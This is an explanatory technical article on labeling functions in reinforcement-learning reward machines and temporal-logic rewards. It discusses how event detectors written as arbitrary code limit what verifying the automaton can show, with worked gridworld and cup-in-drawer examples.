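# Labeling functions in reward machines and temporal-logic rewards: what can still be verified when event detectors are arbitrary code

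## What is a labeling function, and what does it do in a reward machine?

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Someone has to specify what earns reward. For tasks with several stages, this can be done with a reward machine, a finite-state machine that changes state as the agent progresses through the task and outputs reward along the way. *Using Reward Machines for High-Level Task Specification and Decomposition in Reinforcement Learning* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2018) introduced the term. An older approach, dating from the 1990s, states the task as a formula in temporal logic, which describes the order and timing of facts. Compiling the formula usually produces a similar finite-state machine.

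Formal methods, the mathematical techniques for proving properties of hardware and software, work well on automata this small. The automaton's only input is a stream of named events such as "has coffee" or "at the office". A separate component, the labeling function, decides at every step which of these events have occurred. It is usually ordinary program code, often Python, and the theory doesn't restrict what that code may do. A proof about the automaton covers only part of the reward, because it doesn't show that the labeling function detects events correctly.

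### A task that needs memory

The usual model of an environment is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set S of states, a set A of actions, probabilities p(s′ | s, a) of reaching state s′ when the agent takes action a in state s, a reward function r(s, a, s′), and a discount factor γ that gives later rewards less weight. The agent looks for a policy, a rule for choosing actions, with the highest expected discounted sum of rewards. "Markov" means that the next state and the reward depend only on the current step, not on the path that led there.

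A reward without memory is awkward for many everyday tasks. *Specifying Non-Markovian Rewards in MDPs Using LDL on Finite Traces (Preliminary Version)* (Brafman, De Giacomo and Patrizi, 2017) gives examples such as serving coffee only after someone has asked for it, closing every door after opening it, and entering a restricted area only after getting permission.

The standard example in the reward machine literature is an office. Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, describe it as a grid of 12 by 9 cells in which the agent, a robot, observes its own position and moves up, down, left or right. Some cells are marked as coffee, mail, the office, decorations, or one of four locations A to D. The robot picks up coffee by stepping on a coffee cell, delivers it by stepping on the office cell, and breaks a decoration by stepping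 on it. The task is to bring coffee to the office without breaking anything. The robot's position isn't enough to determine whether reaching the office deserves a reward, because the robot can arrive there with or without coffee.

### The machine and its input

The construction starts from a finite set P of atomic propositions, each a named yes-or-no fact about one step of the environment. The office environment has eight: coffee, mail, office, decoration, A, B, C and D. A label is the set of propositions that are true at a given step, and any proposition not in the set is false. Eight propositions allow 2⁸ = 256 labels, and 2ᴾ denotes the set of all of them.

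Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, whose journal version appeared in 2022, give a simple reward machine five parts:

- U, a finite set of machine states
- u₀, the initial state
- F, a set of terminal states, which end the episode
- δᵤ : U × 2ᴾ → U ∪ F, which maps a machine state and a label to the next machine state
- δᵣ : U × 2ᴾ → ℝ, which maps a machine state and a label to a reward

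(In their general definition a machine state outputs a whole reward function instead of a number.) Nobody writes out 256 labels per state. Each transition carries a guard instead, a logical condition on the label, and the machine takes the transition whose guard the label satisfies. For the coffee task the machine looks like this:

| Machine state | Guard | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
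| u₀ (no coffee yet) | decoration | failed | 0 |
| u₀ | coffee and not decoration | u₁ | 0 |
| u₀ | neither coffee nor decoration | u₀ | 0 |
| u₁ (coffee fetched) | decoration | failed | 0 |
| u₁ | office and not decoration | delivered | 1 |
| u₁ | neither office nor decoration | u₁ | 0 |

In the 2018 paper, the guard on the rewarded transition was just "office". The two versions differ only on labels that contain both office and decoration, for which the older machine gives a reward of 1 and the newer one gives 0. The gridworld never produces such a label because each cell has at most one mark, so only nine of the 256 labels can occur there.

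The labels come from the labeling function,

L : S × A × S → 2ᴾ.

The labeling function L takes one step of the environment (the state before, the action, and the state after) and returns the label of that step. In Parac and colleagues' coordinates, for example, L((4,6), left, (3,6)) = {coffee}. A detector is the part of L that determines whether one proposition is true. The office environment needs eight detectors, and each only has to compare the robot's new position with a short list of cells. If the states were camera images, the coffee detector would have to recognize coffee in them.

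In 2018 the labeling function L took only the new state as its argument. In *LTL and Beyond*, Camacho, Toro Icarte and colleagues (2019) extended its input to the whole step, so that a label could refer to events that involve a change of state, such as movement. They state that the programmer selects the vocabulary of propositions and constructs the labeling function if the state variables do not already supply it.

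### One episode in three rows

Over an episode, L produces a sequence of labels called the label trace. The successful run below uses the coordinates from Parac and colleagues. The robot starts next to the coffee, steps left onto it, steps back, and walks down to the office.

| | Start | Left | Right | Down | Down |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environment state | (4,6) | (3,6) | (4,6) | (4,5) | (4,4) |
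| Label | {} | {coffee} | {} | {} | {office} |
| Machine state, reward | u₀ | u₁, 0 | u₁, 0 | u₁, 0 | delivered, 1 |

(Parac and colleagues label the starting position too, hence the empty set in the first column. Toro Icarte and colleagues label only steps. Here the choice makes no difference.)

If the robot skips the coffee and walks straight down from (4,6) to (4,4), its last step has the same starting state, action and resulting state as the last step in the table, so L returns the same label, {office}. But the machine is still in u₀, where {office} satisfies the guard "neither coffee nor decoration", and the reward is 0. The same step earned 1 in the table's episode, and no function r(s, a, s′) over positions can give one step two different rewards.

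### The product process

A robot that chose its moves by position alone could not tell these two situations apart. Its policy has to depend on the machine state as well, and the way to arrange that is to treat the pair ⟨s, u⟩, environment state plus machine state, as the state of a new decision process. This is the product process. While the machine has not terminated, its transition probabilities are

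p′(⟨s′, u′⟩ | ⟨s, u⟩, a) = p(s′ | s, a) if u′ = δᵤ(u, L(s, a, s′)), and 0 otherwise,

and its reward is δᵣ(u, L(s, a, s′)). After termination the reward is zero.

These two expressions depend only on the current pair, the action and the next state. They don't depend on the path that led to the pair, because u already records the part of the path that matters. So the reward is Markovian over pairs, although it is not Markovian over S. Toro Icarte and colleagues observe that a policy earns the same expected discounted return in the product process as in the original environment with the machine attached, so any reinforcement learning algorithm for ordinary MDPs applies. The product process has a larger state space, with 108 positions and four machine states making 432 pairs.

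L is part of the transition function of this process, so replacing one detector with another produces a different decision process, possibly with different optimal policies, even though the building and the automaton stay the same.

The derivation also assumes that L takes only a single step as input. *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics* (2026) extends L's input to the whole history of the episode, to use propositions about how signals evolve over time. The pair ⟨s, u⟩ may then not determine the probabilities of the next label, in which case the state has to include the relevant history. A Python detector that keeps a counter between calls has the same effect.

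### From a formula to the same kind of automaton

Temporal-logic rewards reach this construction from another side. Linear temporal logic over finite traces, LTLf for short, adds a few operators about order to the usual "and", "or" and "not". Brindise, Langbort and Ornik (2026), in *Live LTL Progress Tracking*, give the readings:

- G φ: φ is always true
- F φ: φ is eventually true
- X φ: φ is true at the next step
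- φ U ψ: φ remains true until ψ is true, and ψ must become true at some point

A formula built from these is true or false of a label trace. Alechina and Logan, in *Lecture 2*, write down an office task with both coffee and mail in this notation. Cut down to coffee alone, it becomes

G ¬decoration ∧ F (coffee ∧ X F office).

The formula holds when a decoration never occurs, coffee occurs at some step, and the office occurs at a later step. It needs the X because F counts the present step. Without the X, a single label {coffee, office} would complete the task, whereas the reward machine above would only move to u₁ on that label.

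We can build an automaton from the formula by tracking what the rest of the trace must still satisfy after each label. At the start, that is the whole formula. A label with neither coffee nor decoration leaves it unchanged. A label with coffee and no decoration leaves "no decoration, and eventually the office". An office label after that leaves only "no decoration", and a decoration at any point leaves a condition that no continuation can meet. These four conditions are the automaton's states: u₀, u₁, delivered and failed. Unlike the reward machine, which ends the episode at delivery, the automaton moves from delivered to failed if a decoration follows.

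Brafman and colleagues give a general algorithm on this principle for LDLf, a more expressive relative of LTLf. Each state of their automaton is a set of subformulas that the remaining trace must satisfy. This automaton is nondeterministic, and a standard construction makes it deterministic. In the worst case the final automaton is doubly exponential in the size of the formula, though they note that its size is usually manageable. The last step is to add rewards. Alechina and Logan put a reward of 1 on transitions into an accepting terminal state, 0 on transitions that do not end the task, and a penalty, which can be −∞, on transitions into a non-accepting terminal state. Tools such as Spot and LTLf2DFA automate the translation from formula to automaton.

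This procedure uses no information about the environment. It copies the symbols "coffee", "office" and "decoration" onto the guards without defining what they mean in the environment, so the compiled automaton needs the same labeling function as a hand-drawn one. *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (2021) defines a specification for an MDP as a pair consisting of a labeling function, which classifies states, and a formula. *LANTERN* (2026) defines the product of an MDP with a plain automaton, and L appears in the same place in its transition function as it does above. Brafman and colleagues assume that each MDP state is an assignment of true and false to the propositions, so their propositions don't need to be detected.

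### What became visible, and what stayed a function call

Reinforcement learning methods usually treat the reward function as a black box that the agent can query but not inspect. In 2018, Toro Icarte and colleagues pointed out that there is little reason to hide the function, because reward comes from code that a programmer writes rather than from the agent's perception of the world. The programmer can therefore also show the function's structure to the agent. The original motive for doing so was that the agent might then need less experience to learn, not that the structure would help with verification.

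The visible structure consists of the machine states and the guards and rewards on the transitions. The later paper uses it in two methods. The first generates counterfactual experience. After every real step, the algorithm works out, for each machine state, which state the machine would have moved to and what reward it would have given. A robot that wanders into the office before it has any coffee thereby learns something about how to reach the office later. The second method adds intermediate rewards to guide learning. It computes a value for each machine state, without using L, by treating the machine itself as a small decision problem in which the agent may pick any label at any time. With γ = 0.9, u₁ gets the value 1 and u₀ the value 0.9.

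The counterfactual method takes L as an input but only calls it, passing in a step and getting back a set of symbols. The code that computes those symbols, whether it compares coordinates or runs a neural network, is as opaque to the learner as the old reward function was. *ARM-FM* (2025), a system in which language models write the reward machines, also separates the machine from the labeling function in its prompts. The models write the machine as structured text that lists states, transitions and rewards, and are prompted separately to write each event on those transitions as "a Python boolean function".

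The labeling function L can encode much of the task. According to Parac and colleagues, the labels must preserve enough of the history to determine the reward and the end of the episode. If the coffee detector also fires at the tea machine, no automaton that reads only these labels can reward coffee but not tea. In an actual environment, the machine and L together determine the reward, and *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (2026) calls this pair a "labeled RM".

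### Three separate questions

The automaton itself may be wrong. Its designer may have left out "and not decoration", or drawn a machine that gives a reward for reaching the office before getting any coffee. A reader can find mistakes like these in the table of guards without knowing how L works.

A reward machine can reward the wrong behavior if its detector code is wrong. If the coffee is at (3,6) but the code tests for (3,5), even a correct automaton will reward a robot that arrives without coffee. Toro Icarte and colleagues assume that the detectors work perfectly, but say this is unrealistic in many real-world problems. Parac and colleagues find the same assumption in most of the work on learning reward machines from experience.

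A proposition may not mean what people take it to mean. In the gridworld, "coffee" is true when the robot stands on a marked cell, and people read it as "the robot has coffee". The simulation makes the two equivalent by definition, but in a real building the robot can stand in the right place and have no coffee because the machine is empty or the cup has fallen over. A proposition's grounding is the correspondence between its intended meaning and the situations in which its detector fires. Inspecting the automaton cannot reveal a bad grounding, and neither can a proof that the code meets its specification if the specification is "position equals (3,6)". Toro Icarte and colleagues acknowledge more generally that a policy can be optimal for the reward as written and still have effects the designer never wanted, and that reward machines do not solve this problem.

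## What do hand-written event detectors look like in practice?

In the public code of Toro Icarte and colleagues, the labeling function L corresponds to a Python method, `get_events()`, which takes no arguments, not even the step it labels. The wrapper in *rm_environment.py* attaches reward machines to any environment that supplies this method. At each step, it runs the environment, calls `get_events()`, and passes the result to the machine. It ignores the environment's own reward.

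`get_events()` takes no arguments, so it has to get its information from the environment object it belongs to. Besides the robot's position, that object may hold a step counter, a random number that the agent never observes, or the result of the previous call, and `get_events()` can read all of them. The product process needs labels that depend only on a single step, but nothing in the file enforces this, so an analyst who wants to rely on it has to read every environment's `get_events()`.

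The reward machines are in text files, and the wrapper receives a list of their paths. Anyone can read the guards in these files without starting the simulator. The events have no such file, and the paper describes them in words: the robot is at a marked location, the agent touches a colored ball, a running robot reaches a point on a track.

The wrapper also passes the machine `info`, a dictionary of extra simulator data, so a reward can depend on more than the label. Toro Icarte and colleagues use such rewards for their running robot, subtracting a small penalty that grows with the square of the forces the robot applies to its joints. Reading the guards alone would not show how large that penalty is.

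### How the user supplies a predicate

Some temporal-logic methods require more than a true-or-false result. In SPECTRL, a specification language that Jothimurugan, Alur and Bastani introduced in 2019, the user supplies each atomic predicate as a function from states to true or false. A second function returns a number that is positive exactly when the predicate is true. When the predicate is false, the learner can use this number to gauge how close it is to making the predicate true.

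TLTL, which Li, Vasile and Belta introduced in 2017, requires each predicate to be an inequality f(s) < c, where f is a function of the state and c is a constant. The margin is c − f(s). For "the gripper is within 10 cm of the cup", f is the distance between them in metres and c is 0.10, so at a distance of 3 cm the margin is 0.07. An analyst knows that every TLTL predicate ends in one comparison, but f can still be arbitrary code.

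The label format can also cause errors. SymAware, a Python package with a temporal-logic automaton for the driving simulator CARLA, takes a label as a string of letters. It checks whether each proposition `ap` is true with `ap in letter`, which in Python tests for a substring. This works if every proposition has a one-letter name, but if the names were whole words, the label "cargo" would also make the proposition "car" true. The expression also ignores any letter that belongs to no proposition, so a typo in a detector has the same effect as an event that never happens.

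### Six kinds of detector

How hard a detector is to check depends mostly on what an analyst has to understand besides the code itself.

| Kind of detector | Example | What the analyst has to understand |
|---|---|---|
| Table lookup | The robot's cell is on the list of coffee cells | The entries in the table |
| Threshold on a state variable | The running robot is past point B | The variable's unit and sign, and the constant |
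| Geometric test with a tolerance | Two balls touch | Shapes, coordinate frames, the tolerance, the time between steps |
| Query of simulator state | The physics engine reports that a foot touches the ground | The simulator, and the sensor that would replace the query on a real robot |
| Code with memory | The robot visits a cell for the third time | All earlier calls, and when the memory resets |
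| Learned classifier | A camera image shows a red light | The training data, and how well it matches the images in use |

The office detectors are lookups that a reader can compare with the map in a minute. *Counting Reward Automata* (Bester, Rosman and colleagues, 2023) describes a grid where certain cells show a letter, and a proposition is true when the agent stands on a cell with the corresponding letter. After the agent has observed the letter A some number of times, N, the environment replaces it with B. N varies at random between episodes. The task is to observe N A's, one B and then N C's. Each detector is still a lookup, but the table changes during the episode, so a map of the starting grid is not enough to check it.

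One of the running robot's tasks shows how the choice of threshold can matter. The machine for that task has a chain of six states and advances as the robot reaches points B, C, D, E and F in turn. "Reaches C" could mean that the robot's position exceeds a constant, or that the robot is within some distance of C. If the robot is fast enough to jump over that neighborhood between two steps, the proposition is true from then on under the first definition, and the machine advances, but under the second it was not true at any step, and the machine does not advance until the robot turns around.

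Toro Icarte and colleagues also use a box of moving colored balls, in which the agent is itself a ball. Two balls touch when the distance between their centers is at most the sum of their radii. Since the balls keep moving between steps, a brief contact can fall between two observations. The agent can also touch two balls at once, which gives a label with two colors in it. For a task such as "red, then green, then blue, and no other color in between", the task description leaves open how to treat a label with both red and green at the start.

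What a proposition means can depend on the length of a time step. In *Joint Inference of Reward Machines and Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Gavran and colleagues (2019) describe a car that must stop for exactly one time unit at intersections on an ordinary road and must not stop at them on a priority road. The proposition sp is true when the car stops at an intersection. On an ordinary road, the first sp moves the reward machine to a "stopped" state, and a second sp in a row moves it to a traffic violation state. This works if each step lasts one time unit. If the detector ran ten times per time unit, it would produce ten sp labels during a correct stop, and the machine would record a violation at the second.

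Xu and colleagues also assume that the car correctly senses whether it is on a priority road. In a simulator, that can be a query to the map. Reward machines for four-legged robots use foot contacts as propositions, which a physics engine can report directly but a real robot has to infer from sensors. *Reward Machines for Deep RL* (2024) gives the example of a real vehicle that has to determine from noisy cameras and LiDAR (laser distance sensors) whether a pedestrian is crossing and what color a traffic light is. A simulator query may be one line of correct code, but an analyst can learn nothing from it about the detector that will replace it on the road.

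Event code outside the reward machine literature often keeps state between calls. MiniHack, a toolkit for building game environments, has a *reward manager* that adds up rewards as it checks for events. Its `collect_reward` method returns the total and resets it, so two calls in a row can give different answers. Each event object also stores an `achieved` flag, initially false, and a setting for whether the agent can collect the reward repeatedly. If a programmer forgets to reset the events between episodes, the second episode starts with the event state left over from the first.

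Detectors of physical quantities often need memory for a more ordinary reason. A measurement that jitters around a threshold makes the proposition flip on and off, and the usual remedy is to switch it on at one value and off at another, which requires the previous answer. The reward machine wrapper at least calls `get_events()` only once per step. It saves the result and reuses it for all counterfactual experiences, so these don't advance the memory a second time. (Enough memory in a detector can also take over the automaton's job.)

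Some detectors are learned from data instead of written as code. Hyde and Santos (2024), in *Detecting Hidden Triggers*, object that earlier methods for learning reward machines take the propositions and the labeling function as given. Their method looks for conflicts, where the same state, action and next state earned different rewards at different times. It then searches for an assignment of machine states that removes every conflict, starting with two machine states and adding one whenever no solution exists. The output is a list of particular steps that change the machine state.

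Such a list is another lookup table, but its entries have no names. It may record that stepping onto (3,6) matters, but a person still has to work out that the coffee is there. The method also relies on exactly the same step occurring more than once, which is common in a grid but almost never happens with continuous positions and speeds. *Ground-Compose-Reinforce* (2025) handles simulated robot manipulation and learns what its propositions mean from a limited set of labeled trajectories. It needs no hand-written detectors, but whoever labels the trajectories still has to decide what counts as, say, picking up a block.

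### A cup in a drawer

Suppose a household robot has to put a cup in a drawer. A first attempt at the proposition "the cup is in the drawer" might look like this:

```python
def in_drawer(cup):
    x, y, z = cup
    return 0.00 <= x <= 0.40 and -0.20 <= y <= 0.20 and 0.00 <= z <= 0.15
```

Here `cup` is the position of the center of the cup's base, in meters. The origin is at the back of the cabinet, level with the drawer's floor, and x points out into the room. The six numbers describe the inside of the drawer when it is closed.

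When the robot pulls the drawer open, the inside moves and the six numbers don't. The detector should therefore convert the cup's position to the drawer's own coordinate frame, using the drawer's current position `t` and rotation matrix `R`:

```python
LOW  = np.array([0.00, -0.20, 0.00])
HIGH = np.array([0.40,  0.20, 0.15])

def in_drawer(cup, R, t, tol=0.005):
    p = R.T @ (cup - t)
    return bool(np.all((p >= LOW - tol) & (p <= HIGH + tol)))
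```

The table compares the two versions for a drawer that opens by up to 30 cm. The y and z coordinates are within bounds in every row.

| Situation | x in the room | First version | x in the drawer | Second version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer closed, cup inside | 0.30 | true | 0.30 | true |
| Drawer half open, cup inside | 0.45 | false | 0.30 | true |
| Drawer fully open, cup inside | 0.60 | false | 0.30 | true |
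| Drawer fully open, cup fallen behind it | 0.10 | true | −0.20 | false |

The first version is wrong in three of the four rows, but a test with a closed drawer would not reveal the error. In the second version, writing `R` instead of `R.T` would still give the right answer in all four rows, because the cabinet is aligned with the room, which makes R the identity matrix. The mistake would show up only after someone turned the cabinet.

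The 5 mm tolerance is needed because physics engines let objects sink slightly into whatever they rest on. A cup standing in the drawer might have a height of −0.0003 m, and the first version would return false. But the test still checks only one point of the object. A ladle standing upright would pass even if it is too tall for the drawer to close. A cup that the robot is still holding inside the drawer would also pass, so if the machine ends the episode on this proposition, the robot never has to learn to let go.

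The second version returns true however far open the drawer is, which is a reasonable reading of "in the drawer" but probably the wrong one for "put the cup away". The programmer could make the function check how far open the drawer is, or add a second proposition, "the drawer is closed", next to the first in the guard. Both designs can give the same rewards, but a reader of the automaton can see that the drawer has to be closed only in the second.

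Missing data is harder to handle. In a simulator, the cup always has a position. A real robot would typically locate the cup with a camera, but closing the drawer, which completes the task, also hides the cup. The tracking software may then return NaN ("not a number"), the standard floating-point value for an undefined result. Any <, ≤, > or ≥ comparison with NaN is false, so `in_drawer` returns false and the robot gets no reward for a task it has finished.

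For a hazard, the same rule can hide the danger. Suppose the object is a knife that must stay in the drawer, and the programmer tests directly for the knife being outside, with the same position `p` and tolerance:

```python
def knife_out(p, tol=0.005):
    return bool(np.any((p < LOW - tol) | (p > HIGH + tol)))
```

For ordinary numbers this is the exact negation of the test in `in_drawer`, but for NaN both tests return false. When the tracker loses the knife, a guard written as "not in_drawer" would raise an alarm, but one written as "knife_out" would not. Replacing one guard with the other is therefore unsafe in Python, even though the two are algebraically equivalent.

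Python's built-in `min` can cause the same problem. `min([nan, 0.02])` is NaN, but `min([0.02, nan])` is 0.02. If a detector checks whether the nearest of two hazards is closer than 10 cm, and the tracker has lost one of them, its result can depend on the order of the list. Tracking software that reports zeros for a lost object would be worse for the cup, since the point (0, 0, 0) is inside the closed drawer.

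The detector can check its input and raise an error. The reward machine wrapper doesn't catch errors from `get_events()`, so training would stop. That may be what the programmer wants in a simulation, but it is less desirable on a physical robot handling a dangerous object. The detector can't report "unknown", because a proposition missing from the label counts as false.

OMPL, a C++ library for motion planning, does distinguish a false proposition from an unset one. A program can declare a proposition without setting it, and an unset proposition satisfies neither a condition requiring it to be true nor one requiring it to be false. OMPL reports an error when a program reads an unset proposition from a read-only object. On a writable object, the same notation creates a value for the proposition, so whether the error is reported depends on how the programmer declared the object.

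### Which part is bigger?

Published reward machines tend to be small. The coffee reward machine has four states and six rows of guards, Xu and colleagues use four states to track their traffic rules, and the counting automaton for the letter grid has only two non-terminal states. The detectors for a grid can be even smaller, since a single lookup can evaluate all eight propositions in the office.

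In the cup example, by contrast, the event detector is more complicated than the automaton. The automaton represents "the cup is in the drawer" as one symbol in one guard. Detecting that event requires six bounds, a tolerance, a change of coordinates, a policy for missing data and, outside the simulator, a camera and its tracking software. The task is no more complicated than fetching coffee, but it refers to a more complicated physical world.

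The size of the automaton can therefore be a poor guide to how much of the reward a reader can inspect. But this sample is small and leans toward gridworlds, where detectors are about as short as they can be, so it doesn't support any general ratio of automaton to detector code.

The patrol task rewards the robot for visiting A, B, C and D in order. In ordinary Python, it takes about a dozen lines, with a global variable that records the last location visited. A reward machine replaces that variable with four states and the if-statements with guards, but it still needs function calls to check whether the robot is at a location such as A.

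### Why detectors stay as code

Authors write detectors in general-purpose code largely because it is convenient. Simulators expose their contents as Python objects, so one expression is usually enough to read the position of a cup or the contents of a grid cell. The learning methods only call L, so writing the detectors in a restricted language would take extra work without improving the learning curves.

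Authors can also reuse detectors across tasks. Once the events exist, a new task can require only a new text file. Toro Icarte and colleagues define four tasks over the eight propositions of the office, and ten tasks over the six colors of the ball environment. Their ten tasks in a grid modeled on the game Minecraft use eight events, such as getting wood or using the workbench.

Each new environment needs new detectors, because a test for touching a red ball is no use in an office environment. A common language for detectors would need terms for grid cells, joint angles, contacts, colors and whatever the next environment contains. Python can already express all of these, and the language models in *ARM-FM* also write their detectors in it.

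## Can the labeling function do all the work and leave the automaton trivial?

A labeling function L written in Python can compute the entire reward and report the result as a label, so that the machine only translates the label back into a number. The definition of a reward machine permits this. One machine state is then enough, even if the reward depends on history, provided that a detector stores the relevant history.

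### One state for any Markovian reward

Take a reward function R(s, a, s′) with finitely many values r₁, …, rₙ.

- Add a proposition pᵢ for each value rᵢ.
- Define L(s, a, s′) = {pᵢ}, where rᵢ is the value of R(s, a, s′).
- Give the machine a single state u₀, which it never leaves, and for each i a transition with guard pᵢ and reward rᵢ.

This machine outputs R(s, a, s′) at every step. An environment with finitely many states and actions has finitely many reward values, so the construction covers every Markovian reward in the standard setting. Suppose a driving reward is −100 for a collision, 1 for progress toward the destination and 0 otherwise. The machine then has three guards, and a reader learns from them that the reward at each step is −100, 1 or 0. The rules for what counts as a collision or progress are all in L.

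Toro Icarte and colleagues note that a reward machine with one state can express any Markovian reward. Under their general definition, machine states output whole reward functions, so a single state that outputs R is enough, even if R has infinitely many values and L returns the empty label at every step. These reward functions can also be arbitrary code, so an analyst has to check them as well as the detectors.

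Some theoretical work drops L. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) compares 17 ways of stating an objective. Its reward machines read the raw step (s, a, s′), and its temporal-logic formulas use every possible step as an atomic proposition. Dropping L doesn't affect a comparison of expressive power, because any L can be folded into the machine's transition function, and a machine that reads raw steps can be converted back by giving each step its own proposition. It does make the machine harder to read, since a guard would have to list raw steps instead of using the word "coffee".

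Conversely, a reward machine can't represent even a Markovian task without suitable labels, as Krug and Neider (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines*. If only one state is rewarded, some label has to distinguish it from the others.

### What a one-step labeling function cannot absorb

No L that depends only on the current step can replace the machine's memory. *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* shows this in a short lemma. The agent chooses its action from the environment state and the machine state, so if it acts differently in the same environment state after two histories, those histories must have led to different machine states. In the coffee task, the robot at (4,6) goes left before it has coffee and down afterwards, so the machine needs at least two non-terminal states.

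The same paper gives an algorithm that infers L and the machine together from an expert's behavior. For a patrol of four rooms in a 4 by 4 grid, it found 36 solutions, which differed only in the names of machine states and labels. In all 36, the machine encoded the order of the rooms.

There are two ways around the lemma. The first is to give the detector memory, which lets it absorb any reward machine. The detector keeps a variable m, set to u₀ at the start of each episode. At each step it computes the original label ℓ, reports the proposition for the reward value δᵣ(m, ℓ), and then replaces m with δᵤ(m, ℓ). The outer machine has one state and outputs the reward value that the detector reported. Every episode gets the same rewards as before, but the automaton's state is now a Python variable, which doesn't have to be limited to finitely many values.

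The second way is to store history in the environment state. If S includes a flag for "has coffee", L can read the flag and still look at only one step. This can be legitimate. *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* distinguishes two reasons why an agent may need memory: it can't observe everything relevant, or the task itself depends on past progress. The coffee task arguably needs memory for the first reason, because a real robot that has fetched coffee is holding a cup, which the gridworld leaves out of the state. With the cup included, a one-state machine with the guard "office and holding coffee" is easy to read. In a patrol task, however, nothing in the building records which rooms the robot has visited, so a flag for that would be the automaton's state stored in S.

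### What hidden memory does to the product process

The product process remains Markovian if the memory is a flag that the agent can observe, but not if it is a variable inside a detector. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) describes the machine's role as holding enough memory to make the reward Markovian, and a one-state machine holds none. The pair ⟨s, u₀⟩ contains no more information than s, so the learner again can't tell when the office gives a reward.

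Suppose the agent cannot see m, and the robot has to pass (4,6) again after fetching the coffee. A deterministic policy over positions that goes left there the first time also goes left the second time, so it never delivers the coffee. A randomized policy that goes left with probability p and down otherwise completes the four-move delivery with probability p(1 − p), which is at most 1/4. If the agent can see the machine state, the probability is 1. Showing m to the agent would also restore the Markov property, but m would then be the machine state again, maintained by code that no automaton tool reads.

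Designs that split the memory between machine and detector can fail less visibly. Suppose the programmer keeps the original reward machine for the coffee task, but writes an "office" detector that fires only if its own variable records an earlier visit to the coffee. All real episodes earn the correct rewards, and ordinary Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action, still works. The problem appears with the counterfactual experiences of Toro Icarte and colleagues, which reuse one label for every machine state. When the robot enters the office without coffee, the label is empty. The algorithm therefore assigns a reward of 0 to the same step in u₁, the state in which the robot has coffee, although the detector would have fired there and the step would have earned 1. Toro Icarte and colleagues prove that tabular Q-learning with counterfactual experiences converges to an optimal policy,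 but the proof relies on the product process being able to produce each generated experience.

### The coffee task written twice

The machine for the coffee task, as first described, has guards over "coffee", "office" and "decoration". An equivalent version moves the order of events into the detectors:

```python
def get_events(self):
    mark = self.marks.get(self.position)
    if mark == "decoration":
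        return {"failure"}
    if mark == "office" and self.has_coffee:
        return {"success"}
    if mark == "coffee":
        self.has_coffee = True
    return set()
```

The variable `has_coffee` is false at the start of each episode. The machine that goes with this code has one non-terminal state:

| Machine state | Guard | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| u₀ | failure | failed | 0 |
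| u₀ | success and not failure | delivered | 1 |
| u₀ | neither success nor failure | u₀ | 0 |

Both versions pay the same reward at every step of every episode in the office. A reader who has only the automaton learns very different amounts from them:

| Question | Guards over coffee, office, decoration | Guards over success, failure |
|---|---|---|
| Can an episode pay more than 1? | No | No |
| Must the robot fetch coffee before going to the office? | Yes | Can't tell |
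| Does an early visit to the office cost anything? | No | Can't tell |
| Does breaking a decoration forfeit the reward? | Yes | Only if "failure" includes it |

If someone deletes `and self.has_coffee` from the code, the robot earns the reward even when it arrives without coffee. The second automaton and every proof about it stay the same. In the first version, the same mistake would require changing the automaton, where a reader or a model checker could find it.

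### Counting, in the machine or in the detector

Programmers are most likely to have a good reason to move memory into a detector when a task requires counting. A plain reward machine has finitely many states, so it can't keep an unbounded count, and even a bounded count needs a separate state for each value.

Bester and colleagues extend the machine. Their counting reward automaton has a finite set of states and k counters. Each transition can test whether a counter is zero and can add a constant to it. For the letter task (N A's, one B, N C's), the machine adds 1 at each A, changes state at B, and subtracts 1 at each C. With N = 2 it runs as follows:

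| Label | {A} | {A} | {B} | {C} | {C} |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counter afterwards | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Machine state, reward | u₀, 0 | u₀, 0 | u₁, 0 | u₁, 0 | finished, 1 |

The counter is part of the product state, so the process stays Markovian. The guards show that the numbers of A's and C's must match.

The alternative is to put the same counter in the detector, report "done" when it returns to zero, and have a one-state machine reward "done". This takes a few lines of code and no new theory. Designers have a reason to do it, because a reward machine without counters can be hard to work with. Bester and colleagues also set a task in the office where the agent must collect a random number of letters, make one coffee per letter, and deliver everything. Their automaton needs three non-terminal states and two counters, regardless of the number of letters. The equivalent plain reward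 machine needs a state for every combination of stage and counter values. They had to write programs to generate these machines, which they describe as hard to specify and verify.

Extending the machine with counters keeps its memory visible, but can also make it as hard to analyze as code. Two counters are enough to simulate any computer program, so no algorithm can decide, for every such automaton, whether it ever gives a reward.

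*Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning* (Varricchione, Klassen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more modest extension, adding a single stack, a memory where symbols are added and removed only at the top. A machine with one stack is more expressive than a machine with one counter and less expressive than a machine with two, and standard algorithms can decide which states it can reach. In the paper's example, an agent has to find a treasure in a maze and return by the same route. The machine puts each move on the stack on the way in and removes it on the way out, while the labels indicate only the current move and whether the agent has just arrived at the treasure or the exit.

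With four directions and routes of up to 20 moves, a policy that takes the whole stack as input may have to distinguish about 1.5 trillion possible stacks. Varricchione and colleagues therefore also define policies that use only the top k symbols, and in the maze the top symbol is enough to choose the way back. A learner can use this restriction because the memory has a known structure. A Python list inside a detector could hold the same moves, but the learner wouldn't have the information that only the last entry matters.

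### Trajectory predicates

In *A Hierarchical Bayesian Approach to Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machine*, Zhou and Li (2022) give guards and rewards access to the entire history. A guard can be any function from a trajectory to true or false, and a reward can be any function from a trajectory to a number. Their main example shows the practical motive. An agent has to find a key in one room, unlock the door of another, drop the key and pick up a target. Agents trained with a plain reward machine and hand-chosen rewards made no progress in five million steps. With the same hand-chosen rewards, agents did better once Zhou and Li added terms that count events, such as how often the agent has opened a door before finding the key.

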